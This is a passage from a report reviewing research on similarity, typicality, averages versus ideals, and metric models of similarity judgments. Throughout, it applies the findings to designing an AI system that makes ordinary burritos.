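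The results for faces are harder to interpret because one study found a substantial effect and the other found none. Evers and Lakens suggest that diagnosticity may work only for features people can see, such as the shape of a mouth, not those they have to recall, such as a country's politics. An earlier experiment by Medin and Kroll, which used geometric shapes and rankings, gives this some support. It found the predicted order in 55% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the Dutch students saw the same faces as the American workers, so visible features alone don't guarantee an effect.

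Substitution can't explain the extension effect, because those students rated each pair separately. But it is a problem for anyone who collects judgments by asking people to pick the most ordinary of three burritos. Adding a second bean burrito would reduce the first one's share of the picks, even if everyone still found it as ordinary as before.

### A blank to be filled

Neighbouring options can change how similar two things seem, but Goodman makes a stronger objection to similarity. He calls "is similar to" "little more than a blank to be filled". If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, we may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and then the word "similar" seems to add nothing. If Goodman is right, a system that measured similarity to the approved burritos would get all its useful information from whoever chose the respects in which to compare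 them.

Medin and colleagues accept that things are similar only in particular respects, but they argue that the process of comparing two things systematically determines many of these respects. For instance, when they informally asked people to list the properties of candy bars, nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them. When people compare candy bars with popcorn, being sold in cinemas is by far the most common answer.

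One of their experiments used ambiguous drawings, including one in which the bump on the right could be either a fourth prong or part of the base. Each of 24 students saw it next to a figure with three clear prongs or one with four, and listed what the two had in common and how they differed. For the ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions agreed with the figure alongside and 4.86 agreed with the alternative. People tended to see the same number of prongs in the ambiguous drawing as in the figure next to it.

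The pattern reversed with unambiguous drawings (6.25 against 19.25) because students mostly mentioned the features that distinguished a drawing from its neighbour. Comparison therefore doesn't always make things look more alike.

In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9. They rated some pairs alone, and others with a third word on the screen that they were also comparing with the same standard.

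| Pair | Rated alone | Rated with the third word present |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Black and red | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Skin and bark | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Skin and hair | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Medin and colleagues' explanation is that people notice that black and white are opposites when the two appear alone, but notice that both lack a hue when red is also present. Students rate sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when they judge the pairs separately, but as more similar to sunset when all three words are present.

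Students rated the pairs rather than choosing between them, so one option couldn't draw choices away from another. They also don't seem to have just used more of the scale, since that should have widened the existing gaps instead of reversing them. Complete reversals were rare, though, occurring in two of the eight sets with opposites and two of the 30 sets with metaphors such as skin and bark. Across the sets with opposites, the average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.5 for the opposites and from 5.0 to 5.3 for the other pairs.

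Even within a single comparison, the weight of one match can depend on the other matches. Medin and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose which of two pictures was more similar to a standard. A shared surface feature, such as the same shading, mattered more if the pictures already shared other surface features, and a shared relation, such as "all the figures have the same shading as each other", mattered more if they already shared other relations. This conflicts with the contrast model's assumption that shared and distinctive features contribute independently, if each match counts as a separate feature.

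Medin and colleagues also reply that Goodman overlooks how people combine respects and what they infer from them. Someone who hears that quaggas are similar to zebras would probably guess that quaggas have hooves, even though nobody said in what respect the two are similar, and might be less sure about stripes. They offer this as an intuition, not a finding. Goodman called similarity a chameleon, but they prefer the image of two chameleons yoked together, each of which limits how the other can change.

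This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, but it means that two things don't have a single degree of similarity that holds in every comparison. Medin and colleagues say that their findings constrain a theory but don't amount to a computational model, so an engineer would still need a way to work out which respects people will consider in a particular comparison.

### Both more similar and more different

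Similarity judgments can also depend on how the question is worded. People usually judge more similar pairs to be less different, and the two judgments had a correlation of −.98 for 21 pairs of countries. But Tversky found cases in which the same pair was chosen as both more similar and more different than another pair. Of 30 students asked which pair was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Of another 30 asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys.

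His explanation is that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. Suppose the two Germanys have ten salient shared features and six distinctive ones, which only one of the two has, while Ceylon and Nepal have four shared and three distinctive. If people judge similarity by counting the shared features and subtracting half the distinctive ones, the Germanys score 10 − 3 = 7 and Ceylon and Nepal score 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If they judge difference by counting the distinctive features and subtracting a fifth of the shared ones, the Germanys also score higher, with 6 − 2 = 4 against 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

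Over 20 such sets, the percentage of people who chose the better-known pair as more similar and the percentage who chose it as more different added up to 113.5 on average. The total would be 100 if similarity and difference were exact opposites. By the same reasoning, a burrito with many noticeable ingredients could seem both more similar to an approved burrito and more different from it than a plain one does.

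### Ducks, chickens and South American birds

Context affects typicality even when people have no rival options to consider. The psychologists Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben showed this in 1983 by having people read a sentence about a bird. In one version Mary watched it all day, in another she saw it swimming, and in a third she looked at it on a telephone wire. The next sentence said that Mary was very fond of ducks, and people read it faster when the first sentence suited a duck.

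One extreme explanation is that readers replace the category with a particular member. The bird in "The bird walked across the barnyard" would then be a chicken. Roth (1980), in *Context Effects on the Representation of Meaning*, tested this by asking people how well different things fitted a category word in a given sentence. Their ratings were graded, just as typicality ratings are without a sentence. But she couldn't reproduce them by treating the most strongly suggested member as the standard and judging everything else against it. The ratings also predicted how quickly people read sentences that mentioned these things.

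In another experiment, Roth timed people as they decided whether a category word in a sentence could refer to a particular thing. They said yes faster when the thing suited the context. Typicality ratings given without a context had no detectable effect on these times. She concluded that when a context suggests members with different characteristic properties, it determines the whole order of typicality rather than adjusting the usual one.

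That is a strong conclusion to draw from failing to detect an effect, and it concerns only contexts that point to an unusual part of the category. A request for a burrito may come with such a context. Someone packing for a week's hike might ask for a burrito without naming the kind they want, so a system that looked up the typicality of "burrito" could miss which kind they meant.

Barsalou studied a different kind of context, the point of view from which people judge. *Semantic Memory*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that North Americans changed their ratings of how typical various birds are when he asked them to take a South American's perspective. Evidently they don't just recall a fixed rating for each bird. South Americans might not agree with these ratings, because the North Americans were relying on their own beliefs about South America.

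Real groups do differ, however. According to the same entry, Schwanenflugel and Rey found in 1986 that which birds people in southern Florida consider typical depends partly on whether they are Hispanic. If engineers ask people to rate burritos as a typical customer would, the ratings will therefore reflect the raters' idea of that customer and could differ from the customer's own.

### Attention weights

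Some of these changes are easy to represent with the attention weights of the generalized context model, which determine how much each dimension adds to a distance. Suppose burritos vary in filling (the first dimension) and size (the second), and an approved burrito lies at (0, 0). A candidate at (1, 4) has nearly the same filling but is much larger, while one at (4, 1) is nearly the same size but has a very different filling.

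| Weights for filling and size | Distance to (1, 4) | Distance to (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 |

Someone who cares mostly about flavour would find the large burrito more similar to the approved one, while someone who has to fit it into a lunchbox would choose the other. The burritos' coordinates are the same for both people, and only the weights differ.

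The same arrangement can reproduce Tversky's results for Austria. Put Austria at (0, 0), Sweden at (1, 4) and Hungary at (4, 1), and let the dimensions stand for politics and geography. If politics has weight w and geography has weight 1 − w, Sweden's distance from Austria is 4 − 3w and Hungary's is 1 + 3w. Now suppose that people choose between the two in proportion to exp(−distance), leaving the third country aside. Sweden's share is then

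1 / (1 + exp(3 − 6w)).

Among the students who chose either Sweden or Hungary, 58% chose Sweden when Poland was present and 19% chose it when Norway was present. A weight of 0.55 on politics gives the first figure and a weight of 0.26 gives the second. Both fits are essentially perfect, but Sweden's share goes from about 5% to about 95% as the weight on politics, w, goes from 0 to 1, so some weight would fit almost any result, including the reverse of this one. The weights were fitted to the choices in each context, so they could not have been used to predict them.

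Weights fitted afterwards can make it look as if attention changed when it didn't. For example, half of all people might always think Austria is most like the Scandinavian countries, while the other half always think it is most like the eastern European ones, and people with two suitable options might split evenly between them. When the options are Sweden, Hungary and Poland, Sweden then gets 50% of the choices and Hungary 25%. When Norway replaces Poland, Sweden gets 25% and Hungary 50%. The formula fits these results with a weight on politics of 0.62 for the first set and 0.38 for the second, as if attention had moved towards geography, although nobody's view of Austria changed.

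Weights can predict similarity judgments only if they are derived from something other than those judgments. Tversky's groupings are a reasonable source, since separate people produce them before anyone judges similarity. But in Evers and Lakens' studies, the groupings of countries changed a great deal while the similarity rankings barely changed. Weights derived from those groupings would have predicted changes in similarity that didn't occur.

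Changing the weights on existing dimensions also isn't enough to explain some context effects. *Semantic Memory* cites Medin and Shoben's finding that people judge grey more similar to black than to white when they think about clouds, but not when they think about hair. If lightness is the only dimension, changing its weight multiplies both distances by the same amount, so it can't change which is shorter. A model would need another dimension, and whoever adds it would have to know about weather and ageing, perhaps that grey and black clouds both bring rain while grey and white hair are both signs of age.

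## Averages, ideals and norms in judgments of what is typical

So far, this report has mostly used "an ordinary burrito" to mean one that resembles other burritos. But when people call something ordinary or normal, they may mean that it is close to the average, that they often come across things like it, that it is close to an ideal, or that it is as it should be. An ideal is the value that would best serve a category's purpose, whether or not members usually have it.

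In a hypothetical canteen, each of the four meanings of "ordinary" corresponds to a different amount of salt in a burrito. Every day the canteen sells 60 burritos with 3 grams of salt and 40 with 8 grams. The average is 5 grams, although no burrito contains that amount, and the most common amount is 3 grams. The customers think a burrito tastes best with 4 grams, and the canteen's health rules allow no more than 2.

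Similar gaps exist in real categories. Korman and Khemlani (2020) point out in *Teleological generics* that people park cars as often as they drive them, yet "cars are for parking" seems false. A lock pick that opens any door in seconds is ideal for a burglar, but few people would say things should be this way.

### Things to eat on a diet

Rosch's categories, such as birds and furniture, group things that have a lot in common. In 1985, Barsalou compared common categories like these with goal-derived categories, which group things by the purpose they serve, such as things to eat on a diet or clothes to wear in the snow. His participants rated how good an example each member was. They also rated how similar it was to the other members, how often it came up as a member, and how well it served a goal Barsalou had chosen for the category. For clothing, the last question was how necessary it is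 to wear the item.

In the common categories, similarity to other members was the strongest predictor of typicality, though ideals also influenced it. In the goal-derived categories, similarity to other members did not predict typicality, which depended instead on how close a member came to the ideal. A down jacket is the best example of clothes to wear in the snow because it is the warmest, not because it is like a scarf or boots. Ideals can have this effect even when few or no members reach them, according to *Ad Hoc Categories*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Its example is zero calories, an ideal that few foods to eat on a diet reach.

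Neither a prototype model nor an exemplar model can produce this result from calories alone. Suppose someone remembers diet foods with 20, 60 and 100 calories. The prototype has 60 calories, so a zero-calorie food scores lower than any food with between 0 and 60. An exemplar model also scores the zero-calorie food below a 20-calorie food, because the zero-calorie food is further from every remembered food.

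### Tall trees and wild turkeys

In Barsalou's results, similarity to the average was still the main predictor of typicality in common categories. But Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, found that it mattered much less for trees. Using Rosch's instructions, they asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area and 20 university students to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 species was. They measured similarity using an earlier task in which experts had sorted the same species into groups. They also recorded each species' usual height and how often the experts had called it a weed tree. Weed trees tend to have weak wood, make a mess or grow where nobody wants them.

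With other predictors held constant, the experts' ratings had a correlation of −.59 with weediness, .54 with height, and only .35 in magnitude with similarity to other trees. The paper's text describes these figures as percentages of variance, but its table lists them as correlations, which when squared give about 35%, 29% and 12%. The students' ratings had a correlation of .88 with familiarity, and no other predictor had a reliable effect. Students ranked the Amur maple first although few had heard of it, perhaps because they knew other maples. The species grows to about 17 feet, and the experts ranked it 46th.

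The experts studied by Lynch and colleagues seem to have marked down short trees more than they rewarded very tall ones. The 48 species average about 51 feet in height, while the experts' top ten average about 60 feet and their bottom ten about 29. The two tallest species, at 88 and 85 feet, ranked only 29th and 22nd, though the tallest is also a weed tree. These figures support a milder claim than Lynch and colleagues' conclusion that the best examples are trees of extraordinary height.

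Their ideals also varied with their work. Landscapers and taxonomists gave weight to both height and weediness. For maintenance workers, weediness mattered most, similarity to other trees mattered somewhat, and height had no reliable effect.

Height has no obvious professional use, since the experts rarely mentioned shade as a concern. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height may matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs and other plants. An ideal can apparently come from a contrast with neighbouring categories as well as from a use. In a 2003 study by Robert Goldstone and two colleagues, people who learned a category of computer-generated faces alongside a contrasting one were best at classifying caricatures. A system that learned about burritos by contrasting them with sandwiches might likewise favour the burrito least like a sandwich.

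Other people with practical knowledge of a category also seem to favour ideals. The anthropologist Scott Atran showed pictures of 104 Central American birds to Itzaj Maya people in Guatemala and to students in Michigan. For both groups, small perching birds were the most similar to other birds. The students also chose these as the "true" birds, but the Itzaj chose turkeys, and said that the wild turkey was beautiful and had tasty meat. A "true" bird may not be quite the same as a typical one. Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel (2006), in *Ideals Aren't Always Typical*, cite a closer parallel to the tree study. Burnett and colleagues (2005) found that expert fishermen judged how good an example a fish was by how desirable it was, not by how similar it was to other fish.

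### How much television is normal?

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested whether ideals also affect what people call normal. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third gave a normal amount. These are five of the results:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
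|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |

The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. A formula fitted to the mean answers for all 20 is roughly

log(normal) = constant + 0.76 log(average) + 0.31 log(ideal).

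If two quantities have the same average but the first has half the ideal of the second, the formula gives the first a normal amount about a fifth lower, since 2^−0.31 ≈ 0.81.

In Bear and Knobe's analysis, the average alone explained 93% of the variation, and adding the ideal raised this only to 96%. These figures understate the ideal's importance because the normal amounts ranged from under two computer crashes a month to over 2,000 calories a day, and the average accounts for nearly all of that difference in scale.

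Doctors' lateness and books are among the six exceptions. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six remained exceptions, so they doubt that the normal is simply a mixture of the average and the ideal. They also picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the rate of 14 out of 20 may not hold for everyday quantities in general.

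These are correlations, but another of their experiments shows that learning about an ideal can change what people consider normal. Its 302 participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar", for one second each. The tools varied in length, and each had a grade from A to F for how well it worked for hunting. Bear and Knobe chose the ideal length at random for each person. When people then adjusted a picture to look like a normal stagnar, the length they chose depended on both the average and the ideal, with coefficients of 0.23 and 0.32. Other participants made an average stagnar instead, and the lengths they chose shifted slightly away from the ideal, with a coefficient of −0.17. This suggests that people judging what was normal weren't just misremembering the average. Still, the average and the ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in the normal lengths.

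An "ideal" number of lies could be the number that serves people best or the number that is morally right. Bear and Knobe's questions don't separate these two meanings, so their results show that people's values affect what they call normal, but not whether those values are about usefulness or morality.

### Six salads

Bear and Knobe also studied typicality directly, using descriptions of six members of each of eight categories. Salads were the category closest to burritos. Different groups, drawn from 542 people, rated from 1 to 7 how average each member was, how ideal it was, and how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example it was. The table leaves out the "paradigmatic" ratings.

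| Salad | Average | Ideal | Good example | Prototypical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg lettuce, a few vegetables, decent Italian dressing | 5.96 | 4.21 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Fresh romaine, many vegetables, chicken or tofu, oil and vinegar | 5.43 | 5.16 | 6.20 | 6.33 |
| A little iceberg, croutons, carrot sticks, gooey ranch dressing | 4.79 | 2.83 | 4.18 | 4.92 |
| High-quality spinach, chicken or tofu, fancy homemade dressing | 3.54 | 5.39 | 5.57 | 4.91 |
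| Quinoa, apple, raisins and beets, sesame ginger dressing | 2.35 | 4.22 | 5.20 | 2.64 |
| Old brown lettuce, a few carrot sticks, poor ranch dressing | 1.90 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.60 |

The romaine salad is slightly less average than the first iceberg one but better, and people rated it more typical on both questions. Bear and Knobe combined the good, paradigmatic and prototypical ratings into one score. Across all 48 descriptions, this score rose by 0.52 for each extra point of averageness and by 0.39 for each extra point of idealness. Averageness alone explained 50% of the variation in the score, while averageness and idealness together explained 87%.

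Combining the ratings hides a large difference between the questions. The quinoa salad scored slightly higher than the first iceberg salad as a good example of a salad, but more than three points lower as a prototypical example. Only about nine people gave each of these ratings, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but the same pattern appears across the eight categories. Each category includes a superb member, such as a two-month tour of Europe for vacations, and an unexceptional one, such as five days in Florida with crowded beaches. On average, the superb members scored higher than the unexceptional ones as good examples (6.05 versus 4.57) but lower as prototypical examples (3.99 versus 5.38).

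Rosch also asked participants how good an example each item was. This wording raises the ratings of excellent items, so a designer who wants an unremarkable burrito should be careful about using such ratings.

### Better examples and more typical ones

Kittur and colleagues found the same difference with categories that had no purpose. They taught 90 students to sort figures made of an overlapping octagon and square. In one version, the octagon was larger than the square in category A and smaller in category B. The students practised for at least 200 trials and until they got 12 in a row right. In the test, some pairs contained two members of the same category. One had sizes within the practised range, while the other had sizes outside it that exaggerated the difference between the shapes.

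Students asked to pick the better example strongly preferred the exaggerated figure. Those asked to pick the more typical one were split about evenly, and most of them chose either the exaggerated figures or the familiar ones nearly every time.

This is a serious problem for a conservative concept, which should reject things more extreme than anything in the approved examples. The students considered such figures better than the ones they had learned from. Asking about typicality removed this preference for the group as a whole, but some students still chose the exaggerated figures nearly every time. But real categories rarely depend on a single comparison of size, so the preference for exaggeration may be weaker for burritos.

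In a series of studies, Kim and Murphy (2011) found no evidence that adults regard ideal members as representative of a category. Adults consistently favoured average members, even in categories based on goals. This conflicts with Barsalou's results and with the tree study. The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict, since both of those studies asked for good examples.

The disagreement also matters for inference. People draw stronger inferences from typical members of a category than from atypical ones, as Rips found with robins and ducks. But Rein, Goldwater and Markman point out in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* that most research on this effect used categories whose average members are also the most typical. Such research can't establish whether people would treat an excellent but unusual burrito as a good guide to other burritos.

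### Toxins and green tortillas

Neither averages nor ideals explain why people consider some differences important and others trivial. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin proposed a theory-based account of concepts. They argued that similarity alone can't hold a concept together, because people use their knowledge of causes and functions to decide which similarities count. In one of their examples, someone sees a guest jump into a swimming pool fully dressed and concludes that he is drunk. People wouldn't list jumping into pools with clothes on as a feature of drunkenness, but the observer knows that alcohol impairs judgment and uses that knowledge to explain the jump.

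Knowing what things are for can also make the same property matter more in one category than in another. In the paper with the spoon ratings, Medin and Shoben reported that people consider being curved more important for a boomerang than for a banana, although it is equally true of both. This is presumably because a straight boomerang wouldn't come back.

The account fits the burrito problem well. A burrito with a green tortilla and one with a trace of botulinum toxin may both differ from all five approved burritos. Someone will accept the green one if they know that spinach can colour a tortilla, and reject the other if they know that botulinum toxin can paralyse the muscles used for breathing.

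However, Murphy and Medin's account has no formula like those of the prototype and exemplar models. Ideals present a similar difficulty for models that learn which features members share. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* discusses one such model, which naturally predicts that members close to the average will seem typical but seems to need a "homunculus operating outside the model" to use ideals. An AI system would likewise need accurate information about the purpose of the burrito and the relevant causal facts. If that information wrongly implied that reheating destroys every toxin, the system could approve a reheated burrito that contained staphylococcal toxin, which survives cooking temperatures.

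### A salty burrito and a lobster burrito

Suppose that nearly every burrito in a town contains about 5 grams of salt, roughly as much as health authorities recommend for a whole day. A new burrito with 5 grams is ordinary in the sense of being both average and common, but it is far from the ideal for a healthy meal and doesn't meet the norm set by medical advice. If all five of the user's approved burritos are this salty, neither the average nor the most common amount can show that they contain too much salt. If ideals influence people's judgments about salt as they do their judgments about television, people will consider a normal amount to be somewhat below 5 grams, and a system that follows their judgment will make a slightly healthier burrito.

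Suppose a chef makes a burrito with fresh lobster and a rare variety of corn. It is neither average nor common, but it breaks no rules and may be close to the ideal for a special dinner. In ratings like those in the salad study, that closeness to the ideal would make it seem considerably more typical. By Bear and Knobe's figures, one extra point of idealness makes up for the loss of three-quarters of a point of averageness. A burrito with the lowest rating for averageness and the highest for idealness would score only 0.39 points below one rated 4 on both. A typicality limit based on such ratings would therefore let a system make an unusual burrito if it were close enough to the ideal, which could harm a guest with a shellfish allergy who ate it without asking what was in it.

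How far this trade can go depends on the ideal. Food can have too little salt as well as too much, so a system that moves towards the ideal has a place to stop. In diet food, fewer calories always count as better until there are none left. Judged by calories alone, the ideal diet burrito would contain only indigestible fibre and water. The students in Kittur and colleagues' study also had no obvious stopping point, since an octagon can always be larger. An optimising system tends to push such values to extremes.

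Ideals are safer to use if shortcomings lower a burrito's score but excellence doesn't raise it, which is roughly how the experts seem to have treated short trees. The salty burrito would lose points for its salt, while the lobster burrito would get no credit for its lobster and would fail because it is so unusual. Someone would still have to list the shortcomings, and knowing to include botulinum toxin requires the kind of causal knowledge that Murphy and Medin described.

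## What one fixed metric can reproduce

Tversky's findings led many psychologists to conclude that distance cannot model similarity. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, describe this as the common interpretation of his work. If it is right, it seems to rule out a fixed metric as a measure of how ordinary a burrito is. The argument would go like this:

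1. If people judged similarity by distance in a metric space, their judgments would satisfy minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality.
2. Their judgments violate these axioms.
3. So people don't judge similarity by distance in a metric space.
4. Typicality is similarity to a category.
5. So no metric space can reproduce people's typicality judgments.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because judgments violate the axioms only under some assumption about how to turn judgments into distances, and a typicality rating involves only a few of the comparisons in which people have found violations. The asymmetries, for instance, don't matter for a rating that always compares the instance with the category. The evidence on minimality and the triangle inequality needs a closer look.

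### Similar to itself

Minimality implies that every object is equally similar to itself, and at least as similar to itself as to anything else. Tversky gives two kinds of evidence against this. When people judge whether two identical stimuli are the same, their accuracy depends on the stimulus. In some recognition experiments, people identify an object as a particular other object more often than as itself.

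The contrast model can explain such differences because it makes an object's similarity to itself depend on the total salience of its features. In the earlier example with θ = 1, the prototype has nine features and scores 9 when compared with itself, while the variant has six and scores 6.

This evidence comes from people's mistakes in telling things apart or naming them. Corter notes that many other methods of collecting similarity data don't measure self-similarity at all. Rosch's rating task doesn't either, since it compares a robin with the category of birds and never with itself. A designer wouldn't want to copy the mistakes anyway, because if a user has approved a burrito, an exact copy should count as a perfect match, however plain the burrito is.

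### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky argues against the triangle inequality with an example based on one by William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and in 1977, when Tversky wrote, Cuba was similar to Russia because of their political ties. But Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If we treated these dissimilarities as distances, the route from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba would be shorter than the direct one, which the triangle inequality rules out.

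Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 2, of Cuba and Russia as 3, and of Jamaica and Russia as 9. These ratings violate the triangle inequality, because 2 + 3 is less than 9. If we add 4 to each rating, they become 6, 7 and 13, and the inequality holds because 6 + 7 = 13. Adding 4 moves the zero point but keeps the differences between the ratings the same. A rating scale doesn't establish where zero dissimilarity lies, just as zero on the Celsius scale doesn't mark the absence of heat.

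Adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity rating makes the ratings satisfy the triangle inequality, because the constant counts twice on one side and only once on the other. Ratings without a true zero therefore can't refute the inequality. Tversky accepts this and says only that apparent violations make the inequality a poor foundation for a theory of similarity. Corter adds that the constant may have to be large compared with the ratings, which makes the inequality less plausible psychologically.

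Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, study experiments where people choose which of two things is more similar to a third. If a symmetric measure of dissimilarity agrees with all of these choices, then so does some metric. Adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity between different things makes the triangle inequality hold, and it doesn't change which of two options is closer.

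However, people's choices can rule out every symmetric distance. Suppose people say that x is more similar to y than to z, y is more similar to z than to x, and z is more similar to x than to y. If distance is symmetric, the first answer makes the x–y distance shorter than the x–z distance. The third makes the x–z distance shorter than the y–z distance, and the second makes the y–z distance shorter than the x–y distance. The x–y distance would then have to be shorter than itself, which is impossible.

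### Small mild burritos and large hot ones

A stronger test of the triangle inequality needs a way to locate zero on the distance scale. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati (1982) combined the inequality with segmental additivity, which requires distances along a straight line to add up. For example, the distance from a small burrito to a large one should equal the distance from small to medium plus the distance from medium to large.

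Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of small and medium burritos as 3, of medium and large ones as 3, and of small and large ones as 5. The distances add up only if we subtract 1 from each rating, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. If the ratings for mild, medium and hot burritos follow the same pattern, mild and hot burritos are also 4 apart. By the triangle inequality, a small mild burrito and a large hot one can be at most 8 apart, so their dissimilarity rating should be at most 9. A rating of 10 would violate the inequality, even though the uncorrected ratings satisfy it (5 + 5 = 10).

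Tversky and Gati predicted this kind of excess for separable attributes, which people can easily attend to one at a time. Their coincidence hypothesis is that things differing in two such attributes seem more different than the separate differences allow. They tested it with house plants, parallelograms, simple faces and histograms, using ratings, classification, inference and recognition errors. All of the studies supported it. The size of the effect depended on how separable the attributes were, how obvious the dimensions were and how easily people could tell their levels apart.

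They conclude that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both hold for separable attributes. A designer can therefore keep the triangle inequality by giving up additivity, but that rules out the weighted sum in the generalized context model, which satisfies both. According to these results, the weighted sum underestimates how different people would find a burrito that departs from the approved ones in two ways at once, which is more dangerous for a conservative concept than overestimating the difference.

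*Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, by Gati and Tversky, reports a different problem for such formulas. Its 244 student participants judged two things to be more similar when both gained the same new property. Under the weighted sum, a shared property adds nothing to the distance, so wrapping two burritos in the same foil wouldn't bring them any closer. These findings count against particular ways of calculating distance from objects' properties, but a metric doesn't have to use any of them.

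### A multiplicative version

Yearsley and colleagues used a different assumption to test the triangle inequality. They took Shepard's exponential law as the link between distance and similarity, so that s(a, b) = exp(−d(a, b)). The triangle inequality for three things A, B and C is

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Making both sides negative reverses the inequality, and taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

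s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C).

With an exponential curve, if Jamaica's similarity to Cuba is 0.6 and Cuba's similarity to Russia is 0.7, then Jamaica's similarity to Russia must be at least 0.42. A Gaussian curve allows lower values. If two of the similarities are 0.5, the third must be at least 0.25 with the exponential but only about 0.06 with the Gaussian. Yearsley and colleagues prefer the exponential because the evidence for the Gaussian comes from people with long training on stimuli that are easy to confuse.

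The researchers recruited 431 people online and randomly assigned them to rate either 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other things. In each triplet, the researchers expected A to seem similar to B, and B to C, but not A to C. After excluding people whose ratings varied very little or very much, they analysed 388 participants. They rescaled the ratings from 1–9 to 0–1.

| A, B and C | Participants who violated the inequality |
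|---|---|
| Razor, knife, fork | 59.4% |
| Feather, fur, bear | 54.3% |
| India, Pakistan, Iran | 49.7% |
| Ice, Alaska, Hawaii | 46.7% |
| Jamaica, Cuba, Russia | 41.4% |
| Australia, UK, Zimbabwe | 7.9% |
| Mule, negotiator, counsellor | 7.6% |

If people answered at random, they would violate the inequality 25% of the time. The rate was significantly higher than chance for four of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 general triplets. Yearsley and colleagues then repeated the analysis without answers that made a violation impossible, which raised the chance rate to 33%. The rate was now significantly higher than chance for 14 general triplets but only three country triplets, and three was not reliably more than they would expect by chance.

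Random answering may be too easy a benchmark. If everyone's true similarities were exactly at the limit the inequality allows, random error in their ratings would produce violations about half the time. By that standard, the 41.4% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia is unremarkable, and only the rate for razor, knife and fork is clearly above half.

The conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 also matters because it turns the lowest rating into a similarity of zero, which under Shepard's law is an infinite distance. Someone who gives Jamaica and Russia a 1 and the other two pairs a 2 therefore violates the inequality, because 1/8 × 1/8 is greater than zero. If the lowest rating corresponded to a similarity of 0.2 instead, a rating of 2 would correspond to 0.3, and the same answers would satisfy the inequality, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is less than 0.2. Yearsley and colleagues defend a true zero because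 they think some pairs have no psychological similarity. That is plausible for some pairs, but people who circle a 1 do not necessarily mean that the pair has no similarity.

Yearsley and colleagues claim only to have shown that violations sometimes occur. They acknowledge that they chose triplets likely to produce violations, so the results don't tell us how common violations are in general. In a 2011 study they cite, Voorspoels and two colleagues calculated similarities from lists of features, and the highest rate of violations was 0.13%.

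### Nearest to everything

In 1986, Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson proposed a test that needs no assumption about the rating scale, because it depends only on which item is most similar to each of the others. A category name can be the nearest neighbour of most of its members. For example, if people compare fruits with one another and with the word "fruit", they may judge apple, plum and most other fruits to be more similar to "fruit" than to any other fruit.

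On a flat map, no point can be the nearest neighbour of more than five others, or six if we allow ties. Suppose we draw a line from a central point to each point that has it as a nearest neighbour. If two of these lines were less than 60 degrees apart, the point on the longer line (or either point, if the lines were equally long) would be closer to the other point than to the centre. The lines must therefore be at least 60 degrees apart, so there can be at most six, and six fit only if they are exactly 60 degrees apart, which produces ties. A flat map therefore can't make "fruit" the nearest neighbour of all 20 fruits in a set.

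Tversky, Rinott and Newman (1983), in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, had already proposed a statistic for checking spatial models in this way. For each item, they count how many others have it as their nearest neighbour, then average the squares of these counts to measure what they call centrality. If each of 21 items is the nearest neighbour of exactly one other, the average is 1. If "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of all 20 fruits, and one of the fruits is the nearest neighbour of "fruit", the average is (400 + 1) / 21, or about 19.

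Such a pattern can arise without asymmetry. Rodgers and Thompson report in *Seriation and Multidimensional Scaling* that Tversky and Hutchinson averaged the two directions of each comparison in 39 asymmetric data sets. The difficulty Tversky and Hutchinson identified is therefore separate from the one about North Korea and China.

The limit depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions it is 12 with ties, because the same 60-degree condition determines how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. Mathematicians call this maximum the kissing number (MathWorld, *Kissing Number*). In 20 dimensions, we can give each of the 20 fruits its own axis and place it one unit from the centre. Any two fruits are then √2, or about 1.41, units apart, so every fruit is closer to the centre than to any other fruit.

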